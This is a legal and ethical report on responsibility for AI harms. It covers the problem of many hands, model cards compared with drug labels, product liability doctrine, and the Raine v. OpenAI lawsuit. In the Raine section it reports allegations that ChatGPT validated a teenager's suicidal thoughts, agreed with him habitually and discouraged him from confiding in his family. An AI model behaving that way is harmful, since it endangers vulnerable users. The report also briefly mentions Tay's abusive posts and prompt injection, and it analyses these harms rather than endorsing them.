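People who agree that harm depends on context have drawn opposite conclusions about developers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream, where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. A developer could cite this to argue that fraud is a matter for email providers and the police.

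Widder and Nafus (2022) conclude almost the reverse in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. They argue that when a harm arises from the combined work of many people, none of them can treat their own part as separate from the result. On this view, a developer cannot disclaim responsibility for what happens downstream, because its work helped make it possible.

Each side also needs a premise about who should be responsible. The case for downstream defences depends on the premise that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should do so. Lawyers and economists call this party the least cost avoider, and Narayanan and Kapoor endorse the principle. The case against developers depends on the premise either that anyone who foreseeably makes a harm easier must take reasonable steps to reduce it, or that anyone who profits from a technology's good uses should help pay for the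 bad ones.

Responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most easily, but that party is not always downstream of the developer. A model processes one request at a time, while a developer that hosts the model can see everything an account has done. The developer can therefore notice when an account requests the same bank email in the names of nine banks in one afternoon, even though each request looks ordinary on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect this kind of detection after the fact to be far easier than building safety into the model. A developer may thus be able to detect a fraud that its model cannot, though this is much less likely with open-weight models, whose use the developer cannot see.

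The premise about profit is weaker. Phone companies earn money from fraudsters' calls, but few people think the companies should compensate every victim. It seems to matter more whether a company could have foreseen the fraud and done something reasonable about it.

Both conclusions can be true, because preventing a harm and paying for it are different kinds of responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences downstream, but they also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the social costs of misuse, and they regret that the law has no way to make them do so. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the regulated business that uses an AI system, and would have regulators recognise where developers also shape the risk.

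### The problem of many hands

Even if developers keep some responsibility, it may be hard to say who holds it. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) describes what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s.

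One of Thompson's cases is the official inquiry into the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report that recommended changes to several agencies, but it deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Critics complained that nobody had answered for the key decisions.

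Thompson objects that the involvement of many people excuses each of them less often than they claim. Officials often say that if they had not done something, somebody else would have. If that excused one person, it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other act been sufficient. An AI company makes the officials' excuse when it defends a risky release by pointing out that a competitor was about to do the same.

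He accepts that some of the problem remains, because a great disaster can do more harm than all the harm for which the individuals involved deserve blame. He proposes appointing people in advance to monitor how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it.

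The many people who contribute to an AI system work for different companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, use or regulate AI, based on an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents. The search started from 36 large model developers, so it probably missed many smaller firms further down the chain, and public documents leave out private deals. Companies and data flows also change constantly, according to a Jotwell review of work by Cobbe and colleagues, so the chain that produced a harm may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

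AI components are also harder to tell apart than the parts of a car. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares them to ingredients in a blended soup. For example, a company might build a hiring tool from a general model, past job applications and further training. If a different combination of model, data and training could have produced a tool that behaves the same way, the mixture is non-modular, and nobody can tell from the tool's behaviour alone which component caused it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that each company usually sees only some of the components, which makes the whole system hard to audit.

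This is a serious obstacle, but investigators can sometimes get around it by experiment. If they have access to the components, they can replace the general model, keep everything else the same, and see whether the tool still rejects the same people. The companies would have to cooperate, or a court or regulator would have to compel them.

Some remedies do not require anyone to trace the fault. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating the victim and preventing the harm in advance. The employer could stop using the tool, reconsider the rejected applicant and pay her compensation without knowing which component had failed, but it would need to know this to fix the tool or to recover the money from the right supplier.

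### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. A maker is normally responsible for a machine because the maker controls how it behaves. If the machine keeps learning after its release, neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control it, so it seems unfair to blame either of them for what it does.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned partly from its conversations on Twitter, is a good test of whether technical and social causes can be separated. Within 24 hours of its release in 2016, Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages. No engineer had written them or could have predicted their wording.

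But Microsoft needed to foresee only the kind of harm, not its chatbot's exact words. It chose to let the chatbot learn from strangers in public, and it could have expected some of them to teach it abuse. Thompson applies the same standard to executives who plead ignorance. *What's my role?* reports a similar warning from Cooper, that people can excuse themselves by pointing out that bugs in machine learning are inevitable.

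This objection narrows the gap but does not close it, because a system might still cause a kind of harm that no careful developer would have expected. Nobody would then be to blame, though somebody could still owe compensation under strict liability.

### The moral crumple zone

Unlike a responsibility gap, where nobody can be blamed, a moral crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person, or on only one of several people who share responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers.

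One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

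The pilots did make serious mistakes, including holding the nose up during the stall, and the safety driver in the Uber case was also negligent. Someone described as a moral crumple zone can therefore still be at fault. The label is a reason to find out whether they had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm, and whether anyone else has escaped blame.

### Where engineers think their responsibility ends

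Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems to see how these ideas work in practice. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents, and all but one were men. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought that dealing with it was someone else's job.

Engineers passed responsibility down the supply chain, and even those near the end of it found someone else to take it. Their reasons depended on how close they were to the final product. One, who worked on general tools, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer has used the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, knew that the translations might be biased but thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality services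 to the defence industry was much nearer the users, and was glad that program managers kept him away from them.

A researcher on military AI worried about measurable bias inside cyber weapons but was less concerned about bias in his customers' choice of targets. His division between technical and social harms almost exactly matches the separation claim.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that engineers can work on without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity is a sensible way to write code, but engineers extend it to people and treat the effects of their work on others as a separate task they can hand over.

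Other interviews suggest that more than one group has this attitude. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers wanted to prevent harm but ultimately passed the main responsibility to users. One developer who worked on healthcare felt directly responsible for some users' wellbeing. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine categories of conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for what an AI system does, including the division of responsibility among teams and managers within one company.

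Interviews show what engineers believe about their influence, and these beliefs can be wrong. One team in Widder and Nafus's study removed parts of its software that made it easy to turn a face detector, which finds faces in a picture, into a system that identifies people. Customers could still build such a system, but they had to do more of the work themselves. One company cancelled a customer's contract after the press reported an unethical use. The team and the company both had more influence over how customers used their software than the engineer with the pipes thought possible.

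The sample is small, and Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts and participants' recommendations. They published their findings before ChatGPT appeared and deliberately looked beyond the largest companies, which often build and deploy their own systems. Engineers at today's leading developers might answer differently.

### What happens after an incident

If the main obstacle were finding the responsible party, companies should answer for harm more often when their identity is known. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked for this pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The paper analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, and looked more closely at the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one response.

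They found no sign that accountability was more common when the parties were identifiable. In almost 45% of all incidents, a single known organisation had developed and deployed the system, so it was fairly clear whom to ask. These incidents made up only 33% of those with responses, about 16 of 48, compared with about 22 if responses had been proportional. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of them involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), made up 9.4% of the total but 29% of those with responses.

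However, a tagged response was rarely an admission of responsibility. Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the 163 tagged reports met the database's own definition, which requires an official public response from the organisation allegedly responsible. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, the responses came from parents, the school, the police and legislators. The figures for unknown developers are therefore a better measure of public alarm than of accountability.

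When developers did comment, they often blamed someone else. An algorithm that a hospital used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Even if true, this did not explain why the error rate was higher than advertised.

The database is not a representative sample of harm from AI. It relies on media reports, almost all in English, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. A few contributors, some of them editors of the database, submitted hundreds of reports each. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023. With only 48 incidents, a handful of different cases could change the percentages considerably. Richards and colleagues therefore avoid claims about all AI incidents and compare similar cases within the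 database.

Those comparisons suggest that the law matters more than whether people can identify the company. Seven of the incidents that drew a response involved users harmed by a company that had both developed and deployed the system. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, sometimes under existing trading or data protection law. In most of the others, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay, when no regulation applied.

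## Intended use: model cards and drug labels

The sepsis algorithm had a single purpose, so a hospital could compare its error rate with the one its developer had advertised. Few language models have such a narrow purpose, but developers still publish statements of what their models are for. A developer could cite such a statement to argue that it should be responsible only for harm that arises when people use the model as intended.

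Intended use means the purposes a maker states for its product. Permitted use is what the contract, the licence and the law allow, and actual use is what people do. Someone who stands on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb uses the chair in a way its maker did not intend but nobody forbids. Similarly, OpenAI's terms let the man who asked about his dose do so at his own risk, whether or not OpenAI built or tested the model for such questions.

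Anthropic explicitly separates intended use from permitted use. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* says that its information about the model's capabilities does not "define or expand permissible uses", which only Anthropic's usage policy and terms govern. A business that learns from the card that Claude is good at a task must still check whether the policy allows it.

### The model card as first proposed

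*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card because companies were releasing models with very little information about how well they worked, or for whom. In one of the paper's examples, the researcher Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Each model's card would be a one- or two-page record of its test results, broken down by characteristics such as age and skin type and by combinations of these. The paper notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required a similar breakdown of drug trial results since 1998.

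The card's section on intended use has three fields. In the first, developers describe the tasks they had in mind, as broadly or narrowly as they like. In the second, they name the expected users, such as hobbyists or businesses. The third covers out-of-scope uses, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample entries warns against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

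These fields suit the two models for which Mitchell and colleagues wrote sample cards, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. If a police force used the smile detector to judge whether suspects were lying, anyone who read the card could see that this was not its purpose. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies.

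Later templates have expanded the fields. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps all three, but lets developers describe a model as a general-purpose tool and adds potential misuse to the out-of-scope uses. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes another field for known problems that the producer has "no intent or ability to resolve". The producer of a model without safeguards could list prompt injection there, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model processes. Such an entry would help an engineer decide whether to adopt the model. But readers would learn from it what the producer will not fix, whereas Mitchell and colleagues wanted them to learn where a model would work badly.

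Developers can also release a model before its card. Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose appropriate and inappropriate uses of its models, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A spokesperson said on 2 April 2025 that one was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published it a week later.

### Two cards from Google

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes model cards for both open-weight models and closed models, which customers can use only through Google's services. Its card for one closed model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), describes the model as suitable for users, developers and enterprises, and as designed for "general-purpose, production-ready agents". The card's examples are software engineering, agent tasks and "complex knowledge workflows".

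The card lists a few limitations, including that the model may hallucinate (present false statements as fact) and may sometimes be slow. Google refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for acceptable uses and further limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* likewise refers them to an earlier card. Businesses that build on Gemini 3.8 Flash must also follow separate terms of service.

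Most of the safety results compare the model with its predecessor. On an automated test of Google's safety policies in several languages, the model scored 5.4 percentage points worse. Google's reviewers concluded that the additional failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients would learn that safety had declined slightly outside English, but not how often the model failed or in which languages.

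*Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's card for an open-weight model, describes intended uses in more detail. They include marketing copy, email drafts, customer service chatbots, document summaries and language learning. Google adds that the list "is not comprehensive" and only gives context about uses the model's creators considered. Anyone can download the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what it is used for and disclaims all warranties. Google ran its safety tests without filters, so a deployer has to decide whether the model needs filters and, if so, supply them.

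Neither list of intended uses mentions medicine or hiring, but both are broad enough to include them. The Gemma card does report a score of 61.3% on a set of medical questions with images. That score might help a hospital compare models, but it doesn't measure how often Gemma gets a dose wrong.

Customer service, by contrast, is on Gemma's list of intended uses. If the call centre had replaced its agent with a chatbot built on Gemma, Google could not have said that this went beyond the model's purpose, though it might have had other reasons for not compensating the agent.

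Other developers' descriptions are just as broad. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a wide range of potential applications for its Nova 2 Lite model and tells customers to experiment with their prompts. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as strongest at well-defined everyday tasks, fixing bugs and creating polished documents. These descriptions help customers choose a product but do not define the limits of its proper use.

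### What published cards leave out

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared what published model cards contain with what ethical guidelines recommend. They analysed 26 guidelines, three frameworks for documenting AI, three earlier studies of model cards and ten published cards. They chose five of the cards at random from 22 that the earlier studies had praised, and the other five from those of the 30 top trending models in early 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They drew up a list of 43 requirements from these sources and recorded which ones each source included.

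Nine of the ten cards explained the model's intended uses. The results for responsibility were very different:

| Requirement | Guidelines (of 26) | Earlier studies (of 3) | Cards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name who is responsible or liable | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Explain how to contest harmful behaviour and obtain redress | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Explain how the developer handles liability claims | 1 | 0 | 0 |
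| Explain which responsibilities the developer disclaims | 0 | 3 | 0 |

None of the guidelines asked developers to disclaim responsibility, but all three earlier studies had found disclaimers or licence declarations in published cards. Only one of those studies had found anything about redress, namely that some developers invited users to report ethical concerns. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see model cards mainly as marketing tools.

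The contrast between disclaimers and redress comes entirely from the earlier studies, because the ten cards contained neither. The sample was small, and one researcher did most of the coding in each round. All the cards came from Hugging Face, so the results may not apply to closed models. Developers may also put their disclaimers in a licence or terms of service instead. Even so, cards like these would give the rejected job applicant little help in pursuing the remedies Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

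### How drug labels work

Drug makers also state what their products are for, but American law gives their statements much more force. A company first tests a drug on people, usually in three phases of increasing size, to show that it is safe and effective for a particular condition, called its indication. It then applies to the FDA with a proposed label, which lists the indication, known side effects, warnings and who should not take the drug. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves both the drug and the wording of the label.

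A doctor then decides whether the drug suits a particular patient. The company must promptly review reports of harm from any source and, within 15 days, send the FDA any that are both serious and unexpected. As the Supreme Court of California explained in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017), the company must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard, even without proof that the drug is the cause. It can strengthen a warning without waiting for FDA approval. If its warnings are inadequate, injured patients can sue it under state law.

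Doctors may also prescribe a drug for a condition the FDA has not approved it to treat, which is called off-label use. The FDA approved terbutaline for asthma in 1974. Doctors later began to prescribe it to delay premature labour, and by 2001 this accounted for nearly half of all terbutaline prescriptions. No manufacturer had asked the FDA to approve that use.

Drug companies generally may not promote off-label uses. Courts have protected some truthful promotion as free speech, but a company usually needs a new approval to market a drug for a new condition. The FDA infers a drug's intended use from the company's advertising and conduct as well as from the label. A use does not count as intended merely because the company knows that doctors prescribe the drug for it. By this standard, a developer that advertised a chatbot as a source of health advice could not avoid responsibility by stating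 in its terms that the chatbot is not for medical use.

The stated indication limits what a company may advertise, but the company can also have duties towards patients who take its drug off-label. If an unapproved use is common and carries a serious risk, the FDA's rules require a specific warning about it.

The company usually gives these warnings to doctors. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug maker does not have to warn the patient as long as it adequately warns the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient's history, can weigh the risks and controls access to the drug.

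This system can also fail badly. According to the allegations summarised by the Californian court in *T.H.*, studies from 1978 onwards questioned terbutaline's safety or benefit in premature labour. The FDA did not add its strongest kind of warning against prolonged use for that purpose until 2011.

### Wyeth v. Levine

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered whether the FDA's approval of a label protects a drug maker from lawsuits. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea. A physician assistant gave it by IV push, which means injecting a drug directly into a vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's hand and then her forearm.

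The label warned that the drug could cause gangrene if it entered an artery, but did not warn specifically about IV push. The safer method was to add the drug to a drip, which does not flow properly unless the needle is in a vein. The trial court found evidence of at least 20 similar amputations since the 1960s. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, despite evidence that the assistant had exceeded the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain. The court reduced the award because she had already settled with the clinic and the assistant.

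Wyeth argued that federal law barred the claim because the FDA had approved the label. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It found that Wyeth could have complied with both federal and state law by strengthening the warning itself, that there was no evidence the FDA would have rejected the change, and that Congress had not meant to prevent such lawsuits. It held that a manufacturer is responsible for the content of its label "at all times". Ellison and Martin (2009), two lawyers who analysed the decision for the industry, called it fact-specific and narrower than it could have been. A company might still win if it could show that the FDA would have refused the warning.

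If approval by an expert agency did not protect Wyeth, a model card that no agency has reviewed is unlikely to protect a developer. The case also suggests that a general warning may not be enough, since Wyeth had warned about gangrene but not about the procedure most likely to cause it. Similarly, if a developer's own tests show that its model often gets the doses of one class of drugs wrong, the developer has told a hospital very little by warning about hallucinations in general. However, Levine could point to decades of reported injuries and a safer alternative, and someone harmed by a chatbot might have neither.

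### T.H. v. Novartis and modified models

In *T.H.*, twins sued Novartis over a drug their mother had taken while pregnant with them. She took generic terbutaline in 2007 to delay labour, and the twins were later diagnosed with autism. Novartis had not made the pills and had sold the rights to Brethine, the original branded version, in 2001. The twins claimed that Novartis should have warned about risks to the fetal brain while it still controlled the label. The Supreme Court of California let the case go ahead. The court had to assume that the twins' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the drug had harmed them.

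The court's main reason was that Novartis had controlled the warning. Federal law required generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label exactly, and only the brand-name company could strengthen it, so Novartis could foresee that generic labels would repeat any omission. Novartis already had to keep the label accurate, and a duty to users of generics would add nothing to that work. The duty would also preserve the incentive to update the label after generics had taken most of the market.

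All seven judges agreed on this duty, but only four agreed that Novartis could remain liable after the sale, according to the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings in *California Supreme Court Recognizes "Innovator Liability"*. Citeline's *Brand-Name Drug Makers' Duty To Warn Extends After Product Sale* reported that the dissenting judges warned of "liability in perpetuity". Most American courts that have considered the question have refused to hold brand-name companies responsible for harm from generics at all.

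The decision could matter for open-weight models, because businesses often modify them and pass them on. Suppose a start-up downloads a model, trains it further on medical conversations and sells it as a health app. The app gives the man the wrong dose, and he sues the original developer.

The developer would be in a better position than Novartis in most respects. The start-up can retrain the model, test it and write its own warnings, whereas a generic manufacturer has to copy the label. The Californian court said it might reconsider the brand-name company's duty if generic manufacturers gained the power to change their labels. It also distinguished an earlier case, *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which makers of pumps and valves owed no duty over asbestos in replacement parts made by other companies. If the start-up's own training introduced the error, the developer is more like the pump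 makers than Novartis.

The man's case would be stronger if the original model already had the error and the developer knew about it but left it out of the card. Businesses further down the chain rely on the original card. In *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it* (2026), for example, NVIDIA offers one of Google's models for commercial use, says that it did not develop the model, and refers readers to the original card. A developer can expect such reliance, just as Novartis could expect generic manufacturers to reuse its label.

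A model card might also resemble a job reference. The court relied partly on an earlier case in which a school district had written a misleading recommendation for a former employee, who then molested a student at another school. The district could be liable to the student, who had never seen the letter, because it had given false information that created a foreseeable risk of physical injury. This reasoning could help the man in hospital, but not the job applicant, who suffered no physical harm.

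Releasing a model's weights is a little like selling the rights to a drug, because the developer gives up control over later copies. The majority in *T.H.* judged Novartis by what it should have done while it still had control. By that reasoning, a developer could remain responsible for risks it knew or should have known about when it released the model. But the court also thought the duty was fair because a brand-name company gets a temporary monopoly in return. A developer that gives its model away gets no monopoly, and copies may circulate indefinitely. The case therefore seems to support at most a narrow duty to describe the model's risks accurately at release, and even that would be new law.

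### Whether a stated purpose limits responsibility

The argument for limiting responsibility to intended uses is reasonable for a product with a narrow purpose. Its maker cannot test every use, so it tests the intended ones and tells customers what they are. A customer who uses the product for something else knows that nobody has checked whether it will work. The police force with the smile detector would be in that position, and it would be hard to blame the developer for a wrongful arrest unless the developer had encouraged that use.

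General-purpose models do not fit this argument, because almost any lawful task falls within their stated purpose. A developer that sells a model for all knowledge work cannot plausibly say it did not foresee a particular knowledge task. Developers advertise the breadth of their models in one document and make customers responsible for whether the model suits a task in another. A drug company cannot do this, because the indications on the label limit what it may advertise.

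Regulators also don't usually approve model cards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations, but no authority has to approve this information before release. When the man asks a chatbot about his dose, no prescriber is involved, so he has to make the doctor's judgement himself, probably without having seen a model card.

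Developers could reply that requiring approval for every use would block tools that are valuable because they are general. Testing a drug for one indication often takes years, but a language model has thousands of uses and developers replace their models quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists three successive versions of Gemini Flash with dates in July, August and September 2026. By the time a regulator had approved one version for summarising contracts, the developer might have withdrawn it. Users, including those who cannot afford a lawyer or a doctor, would lose a great deal.

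This reply is a convincing objection to approving each use in advance, but drug law doesn't require that either, since it lets doctors prescribe off-label. It also requires manufacturers to review reports of harm, warn about risky uses that have become common, and answer in court for inadequate warnings, and none of these duties depends on a narrow indication. A developer that hosts its own model can find out whether many people ask about doses. If they do, it could test the model on those questions, publish the error rates, and tell users the rates when they ask about doses, without delaying the release of anything else.

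Reports of harm would be harder to collect for AI than for drugs. A doctor treating a bad reaction will usually ask what the patient has taken, but may not think to ask whether a chatbot suggested it. Developers might also respond to liability by adding so many warnings that users ignore them all. Novartis raised the same objection in *T.H.*, but the court found no sign of a surge in warnings since 2008, when a lower California court first recognised this kind of liability. Drug companies also have no duty to warn about speculative risks. But drug warnings go mainly to trained professionals, so this evidence is only moderately reassuring about chatbots that anyone can use.

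### When a professional uses the model

The comparison with drugs works better when a professional deployer stands between the developer and the person affected. Suppose a hospital uses a model only to suggest doses for patients with kidney disease, and a pharmacist checks each suggestion against the patient's records and can reject it. This use is narrow enough to test properly. In the United States, software that a company intends for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, and the FDA may then have to review it for that purpose.

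A developer has a good case for leaving much of the responsibility with a hospital that uses its model, provided the developer has disclosed what it knows about the model's errors. A doctor can weigh a drug's risks because the label describes them in detail, but a pharmacist who knows only that the model may hallucinate cannot tell which of its suggestions to check.

An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants is also a professional deployer, but it fits the doctor's role less well. It can define the job, test the tool on past applications and decide how much weight to give the scores. But doctors have a professional duty to act in their patients' interests, whereas recruiters work for the employer, whose interest in filling a vacancy cheaply may conflict with the applicant's interest in a fair assessment. A recruiter who has to rush through the scores also cannot exercise the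 judgement that the learned intermediary rule depends on. If the developer knows its customers use the tool this way, a warning to the employer does little to protect the applicant.

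## Foreseeable misuse and product liability

A careful hospital or employer can catch some of a model's mistakes before they hurt anyone. Someone using a chatbot alone at home lacks that protection, and if they are harmed, the developer may argue that the user broke its rules. Makers of cars and power tools have used this misuse defence for decades, and courts have set fairly clear limits on it. Whether those limits protect chatbot users depends on how product liability works and whether it applies to chatbots.

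### How a product claim works

William Greenman was using a home workshop tool when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck him on the forehead. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the Supreme Court of California held the tool's maker strictly liable. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* quotes the court's reasoning that manufacturers, rather than people who are "powerless to protect themselves", should bear the cost of such injuries.

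A claimant has to show that the thing was a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect occurs when one item departs from its design, such as a cracked bottle. This is rare in software because every copy is the same. A design defect makes every item dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that the maker knew or could have known about. The man who took the wrong dose could claim that the developer had designed the model to answer dosing questions too confidently, or had not told users how often the answers were wrong.

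California has two tests for a design defect, which its supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The second compares the design's risks with its benefits, taking into account the cost of a safer alternative and its disadvantages for users. This comparison is similar to the one in a negligence case, so strict liability for designs is less strict than its name suggests. The main differences are that the jury judges the product instead of the maker's conduct, and that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

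The maker can also argue that the injured person was partly at fault. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after his car hit a barrier and the door flew open. There was evidence that he had been drinking, had not locked the door and was not wearing a seat belt. The court decided that a jury could reduce the damages by the driver's share of the fault, even in a strict liability claim. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and put 30% of the fault on the person who died, the family would receive $7 million.

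### Why foreseeable misuse does not free a maker

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in a collision, even when the driver's own mistake caused it. General Motors had argued that it had no such duty because people don't buy cars to crash them. The court rejected this argument because collisions are a foreseeable result of driving.

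Product liability law can hold a maker responsible for foreseeable misuse even when the manual forbids it, partly for practical reasons. A maker can anticipate a common mistake once and design against it for millions of customers, whereas some customers will keep making it despite the manual's warnings. If a written prohibition were enough to avoid liability, a maker could also forbid any dangerous use and would have little reason to fix the danger.

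California still allows a narrow misuse defence. Under the state's standard jury instructions, the maker has to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Misuse that doesn't meet this standard can still reduce the damages as part of the user's own fault.

However, foreseeing a misuse does not make a maker liable for it. Knife makers know that people cut themselves, but a blunt knife is useless, so the sharp blade is not a defect. The claimant must still show that a safer design would have been worth adopting, or that a warning would have helped prevent the harm.

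### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. They allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information.

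The Raines blame GPT-4o's design, citing its memory of personal details, its human-like manner, its habit of agreeing with the user and its readiness to keep a conversation going. They also allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release the model before a rival Google product, and that no one stepped in although OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Their claims include wrongful death, as well as strict liability and negligence over both design and warnings. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raines rely on the consumer expectations test. Besides damages, they asked for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

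OpenAI answered in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It attributed the harm, so far as it had any cause, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms prohibited people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and prohibited anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis services or to people he trusted more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that others had failed to respond to signs of his distress. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from some claims over other people's content.

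The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". No court has yet decided which account is right.

### The misuse defence as an argument

OpenAI's misuse defence works as a complete defence only if three claims are true:

1. OpenAI's rules forbade what Adam did.
2. A maker cannot reasonably foresee a use that it has forbidden.
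3. A use that the maker could not reasonably foresee breaks the chain of causation between the product and the harm.

The claim that OpenAI's rules forbade Adam's use of the chatbot is partly right. He was under 18, and OpenAI says he evaded its safeguards. But the usage policy then in force prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave promoting suicide or self-harm as an example. A teenager who tells a chatbot he feels hopeless is probably not promoting either. Much of the Raines' complaint also concerns the chatbot's conduct, such as its alleged advice to keep things from his family, which no rule for users covers.

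The weakest claim is that forbidden uses are unforeseeable. OpenAI's policy named self-harm, and a company cannot easily list a use and then say it never expected anyone to attempt it. OpenAI had also trained the model to direct people in distress to crisis services and built a system to flag their messages. The 100 referrals are good evidence that the company took the risk seriously, and therefore that it knew about it. In October 2025, six months after Adam's death, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it then reported.

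A developer that left self-harm out of its policy would be no better off, since anyone who runs a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people can expect some of them to be suicidal. The prohibition only removes any doubt that the developer foresaw the risk. This weakens an objection OpenAI could raise, that treating every prohibition as an admission punishes companies for writing rules and would lead cautious lawyers to advise prohibiting as little as possible. A vague prohibition would prove much less, as when a policy bans everything illegal and a user then commits an obscure crime.

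Under the law, unforeseeable use generally breaks causation, at least when the use is extraordinary enough, but this does not help OpenAI if the use was foreseeable. OpenAI might do better to argue that Adam evaded the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. That argument would depend on the full record of his conversations and on whether the safeguards failed because of anything he did. OpenAI itself wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", a weakness in the product that an ordinary user could run into without trying.

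### Causation and shared fault

OpenAI has a better argument that does not depend on the terms. The Raines have to show that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death. If he had been at serious risk for years, and if he could have found the same information elsewhere, a safer chatbot might not have saved him. A jury may find it very hard to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in his life.

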